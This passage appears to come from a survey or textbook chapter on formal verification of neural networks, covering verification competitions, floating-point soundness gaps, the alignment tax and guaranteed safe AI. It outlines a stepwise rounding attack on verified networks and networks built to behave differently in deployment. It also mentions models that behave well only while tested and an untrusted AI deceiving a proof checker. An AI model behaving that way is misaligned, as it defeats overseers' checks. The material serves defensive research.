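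The language for writing properties has also improved. VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, can express queries that compare two networks or two runs of the same network, which are needed to check equivalence and monotonicity. The verifier in *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) also checks fairness, malware detectors and models of power grids. These checks are closer to what a bank or grid operator cares about, but someone still has to decide which property would prevent the harm.

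### The running program may differ from the verified model

Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but computers round after every operation, so even the order of an addition can matter. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers near $10^8$ are 8 apart, and therefore

$$(10^8 + 1) - 10^8 = 0, \qquad (10^8 - 10^8) + 1 = 1.$$

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point errors to find adversarial examples that a complete verifier had ruled out, without changing the network.

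1. Take an image for which the verifier proves robustness, and darken it until the proof only just succeeds. Darkening it by another ten-millionth should make the proof fail.
2. Use the verifier to find the image within the radius on which the correct class has the smallest lead.
3. Change small patches of that image at random, by at most 0.0000002 per pixel, and keep the changes that reduce the lead. Stop when the program misclassifies the image.

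Step 1 relies on the fact that the smallest lead within the radius changes smoothly as the image does. If this lead is positive for one image and negative for another, it must pass through values arbitrarily close to zero between them, where rounding can decide the class. The attack worked on several implementations of the same network, on ordinary and graphics processors, but each implementation needed its own adversarial images.

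The transfer condition for surrogates can also be applied to rounding. If rounding provably changes each score by at most $\delta$, a proof about the exact network also holds for the program wherever the winning class leads by more than $2\delta$. The verifier must also allow for its own rounding errors. Jia and Rinard warn that tuning a verifier's tolerance is not enough, and recommend either modelling the arithmetic conservatively or using networks that compute with low-precision whole numbers, such as binarized networks.

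Rounding is a greater danger when an attacker also supplies the network. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order or precision of the computer's operations and behave differently in deployment. A simplified version could compute the sum above, multiply it by 1,000 and add the result to one class's score. The predicted class would then depend on the order of addition. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable, including those that track their own rounding errors, because even those bound the network's output in exact arithmetic rather than the output of the deployed program. A company that buys a network because of its certificate should therefore have it verified for the hardware and software it will run on.

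Verifying the program's code directly would close this gap, but the tools aren't ready. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight software verifiers on 912 small C programs with known answers, allowing 900 seconds of processor time for each program. The programs ranged from single activation functions to networks of 170,000 parameters. On average, a verifier was right on 11% of the programs and wrong on 3%, so about a fifth of its answers were wrong. None could reliably check more than one layer at a time.

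Rounding seems to matter less when nobody is exploiting it. Manino and colleagues translated 208 queries with known violations from the usual network format into C, and reproduced a violation for all but two. This result covers only violations, so it doesn't show that proofs remain valid after translation as often.

Developers also often round a network's weights to make it smaller. Tumlin and colleagues let the weights in one layer of an MNIST network vary by as much as rounding to eight bits would change them. Their verifier proved that the predicted class stayed the same for 69 of 100 images, while an earlier method proved this for 13. Their verifier doesn't yet model the whole-number arithmetic that rounded networks often use.

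### Which networks verifiers can handle

The yearly verification competition gives the best picture of what is feasible. The regular track in 2026 had 13 tools and 3,373 queries. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164, or 94%. A deliberately simple program that tries an attack and then computes bounds solved 1,551, so nearly half the queries did not need an advanced verifier.

The table gives the best result by a single tool on some of the benchmarks. A query counts as solved if the tool proved the property or found a violation.

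| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Queries solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Image generators | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Residual network, Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 178 of 200 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Binarized networks, traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 36 of 45 |
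| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but tools solved every query about it. Some of those queries allow only one pixel to change, whereas the transformer queries allow all of them to change. Transformers also multiply computed values together, and products are hard to bound tightly. The benchmark's designers had also removed the transformer queries that a simple method could prove.

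The table leaves out a tool called ACT, which reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries. The benchmark's designers had removed most queries with violations, and they caution that the benchmark may not expose a faulty verifier. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks, so its perfect score needs independent confirmation.

Verification tools found a violation in all 36 of the traffic-sign queries they solved. No tool proved a binarized network robust, even for one image and a change of one grey level. The tools were general-purpose verifiers, and a solver that handles counting constraints directly, such as Jia and Rinard's, might do better.

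Even networks trained on proved bounds can be hard to verify. Kaulen contributed six such networks, and α,β-CROWN could not settle 5% of 60,000 robustness queries about them within 1,000 seconds each. At a radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, widening the network raised standard accuracy from 83.5% to 85.4% but lowered certified accuracy from 66.0% to 60.3%, because more queries timed out. A developer may have to choose between a more accurate network and one that can be proved robust on more inputs.

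More hardware has not solved this yet. Verifiers usually run on one graphics processor, and the whole computation has to fit in its memory. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) tried two ways of splitting the work between two processors.

- Each processor handles part of every layer. This halved the peak memory, but some hidden neurons got only interval bounds. In a six-layer network, the output bounds moved by up to 792, which would make them useless for most proofs.
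- Each processor stores half the weights, and they briefly assemble the full weights of each layer when it is needed. This cut peak memory by 34 to 39% in wide networks, with identical bounds.

The second method saved almost no memory in branch and bound. For one MNIST network, the weights took up 1.5 megabytes and the adjustable slopes of the lines that enclose each ReLU about 1.5 gigabytes, because the verifier stores a separate set of slopes for every case. Vorobyov and Ilyushin propose sharing these slopes between processors as the next step.

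If a proof is infeasible, a verifier can still give a statistical guarantee. Tumlin and colleagues include a mode that samples inputs from the allowed set and estimates how the network behaves on nearly all of them. The work depends mainly on how long the network takes to run, so the method also suits large models. But an attacker can search for the rare inputs that sampling missed.

### The alignment tax

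In AI safety, the alignment tax is the performance, time or money that a developer gives up to make a system safe. Examples include the accuracy lost in certified training and the extra compute needed for sparse language models.

A developer may refuse to pay this tax even when it would benefit society as a whole. Let $L$ be the damage from an accident, $p$ the amount by which verification lowers its probability, and $s$ the share of the damage that the developer would have to pay. If the tax is $c$, then

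$$\text{society gains if } pL > c, \qquad \text{the developer gains if } spL > c.$$

Suppose an accident would cost \$1 billion, verification makes it 0.1 percentage points less likely, and the developer would pay for a fifth of the damage. On average, verification then saves society \$1 million in damage, of which the developer saves \$200,000. If verification costs \$500,000, it is worthwhile for society but not for the developer.

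Competition makes this worse, because a developer willing to pay for verification may lose customers to a rival with a cheaper or more accurate product. If each expects the other to skip verification, both may skip it, even if they would prefer a market in which everyone verified. Liability and insurance can raise $s$, and a regulator can remove the incentive to skip verification by keeping unverified products off the market.

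The incentive to verify networks is strongest in aviation. Engineers at Collins Aerospace, who contributed a benchmark to VNN-COMP 2026, write that certification authorities will approve safety-critical products based on machine learning only if the developers use high-assurance design and verification methods. The networks in their benchmark estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. Seven tools settled all 62 queries, proving 45 properties and finding violations of 17. By contrast, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of robustness but does not prescribe formal proofs.

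### Narrow systems and frontier language models

Verifying the Collins networks is worth the expense because they do one job, engineers can write down what the networks must never do, and competitors' products have to pass the same approval. The small controllers that researchers have proved stable are similar, except that not all of them need a regulator's approval.

Frontier language models differ on all three points. People use them for thousands of tasks, nobody has a formula that defines a harmful answer, and their developers compete mainly on capability. They are also far too large for current verifiers. GPT-3, from 2020, already had 175 billion parameters, about 1,300 times as many as VGG-16.

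A developer can instead verify a small part of the system around the language model. One set of queries in the competition tests classifiers with about 4,000 parameters that screen messages for a chatbot. One of these classifiers detects when a user asks whether the chatbot is human, so that the chatbot can answer truthfully. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which the classifier takes as input. The property to verify is that the classifier gives the right class to every point in a box around a sentence and its paraphrases.

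Two tools settled all 1,080 of these queries and found violations in 662, even though the classifiers had been trained to withstand attacks within such boxes. Some violations may be harmless, because many points in a box correspond to no actual sentence. A paraphrase that nobody thought of may also lie outside the box. The classifier is easy to verify, but the proof does not cover the language model that produces the 30 numbers.

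### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that simple, readable models are often as accurate as complicated ones on structured data with meaningful features. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending and that may draw on more than 130 factors. A list of three rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately.

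Rudin also objects to explaining a black box with a second model. An explanation that matched the original everywhere would be equivalent to the original, so any simpler explanation must be wrong for some people. A company may still prefer the black box because it can sell a secret model more easily, while an error harms the defendant. In the terms used above, the company's $s$ is small. Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

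Additive networks support this view, since they lost little accuracy when most interactions were left out. But a poorly chosen restriction can reduce accuracy a lot, as non-negative weights did on the loan data, and Rudin's claim is weaker for photographs and text. Still, the proposal sensibly puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants a black box. A bank, for example, would first have to train a good interpretable model and show that it does worse than the black box.

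### Guaranteed safe AI and Dickson's objections

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to get guarantees for much more powerful systems. It has three parts: a model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI's actions meet the specification according to the model. The stability proofs for controllers are a small example, with equations of motion as the world model and settling at the target as the specification.

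Their best argument is that nobody has to understand or verify the most powerful AI itself. An untrusted AI could write a controller or a plan together with a proof, and a much simpler program could check the proof. If the AI made a mistake or tried to deceive, the check would fail. This would avoid the problem of size, because only the AI's output would need a proof.

Andrew Dickson replies in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, which only approximate the world. For the threats that worry people most, nobody has an adequate model or could take detailed enough measurements to use one. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, for instance, would require a model of its effects on the human body. Dickson also doubts that AI will remove these obstacles soon enough.

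AI has already made verifiers much easier to build. The runner-up in the 2026 competition was Vibecheck, a verifier that two researchers built in two months with the programming assistant Claude Code. It solved 3,108 queries, only 56 fewer than the winner, and gave no incorrect answers. But Dickson's main objection stands, because a better verifier does not supply a missing model of the human body. Guaranteed safe AI is therefore limited to areas with good models, such as software, chip designs and simple machines. It is realistic to aim for a proof that a plan won't crash a power grid's control software, but not for a proof that the plan will harm nobody.

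### The dispute over mechanistic interpretability

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, is a poor use of research effort. This field includes the search for circuits in language models. They compare large models to other complex systems, such as the weather, whose behaviour nobody can reduce to a few simple parts. In their view, a description short enough for a person to understand would leave out most of what the model does. They also say that years of work have produced few practical results, and they recommend studying patterns across many neurons at once.

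Sparse training partly addresses this objection because it changes the model instead of trying to compress an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues used their description of the bracket circuit to correctly predict how to fool the model, a practical result, though on a tiny task. But most of the weights in their sparse model still lack a reliable description, and training a frontier model this way would take too much compute.

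Barez and colleagues still see a reason to continue, because tests of behaviour can miss a model that behaves well only while it is being tested, and evidence from inside the model might reveal this. They acknowledge that current methods may not be good enough, and list false confidence from a partial explanation among the risks. Developers can reduce that risk by treating a circuit as a hypothesis about where the model will fail and testing it on new inputs. They should still use other safeguards.
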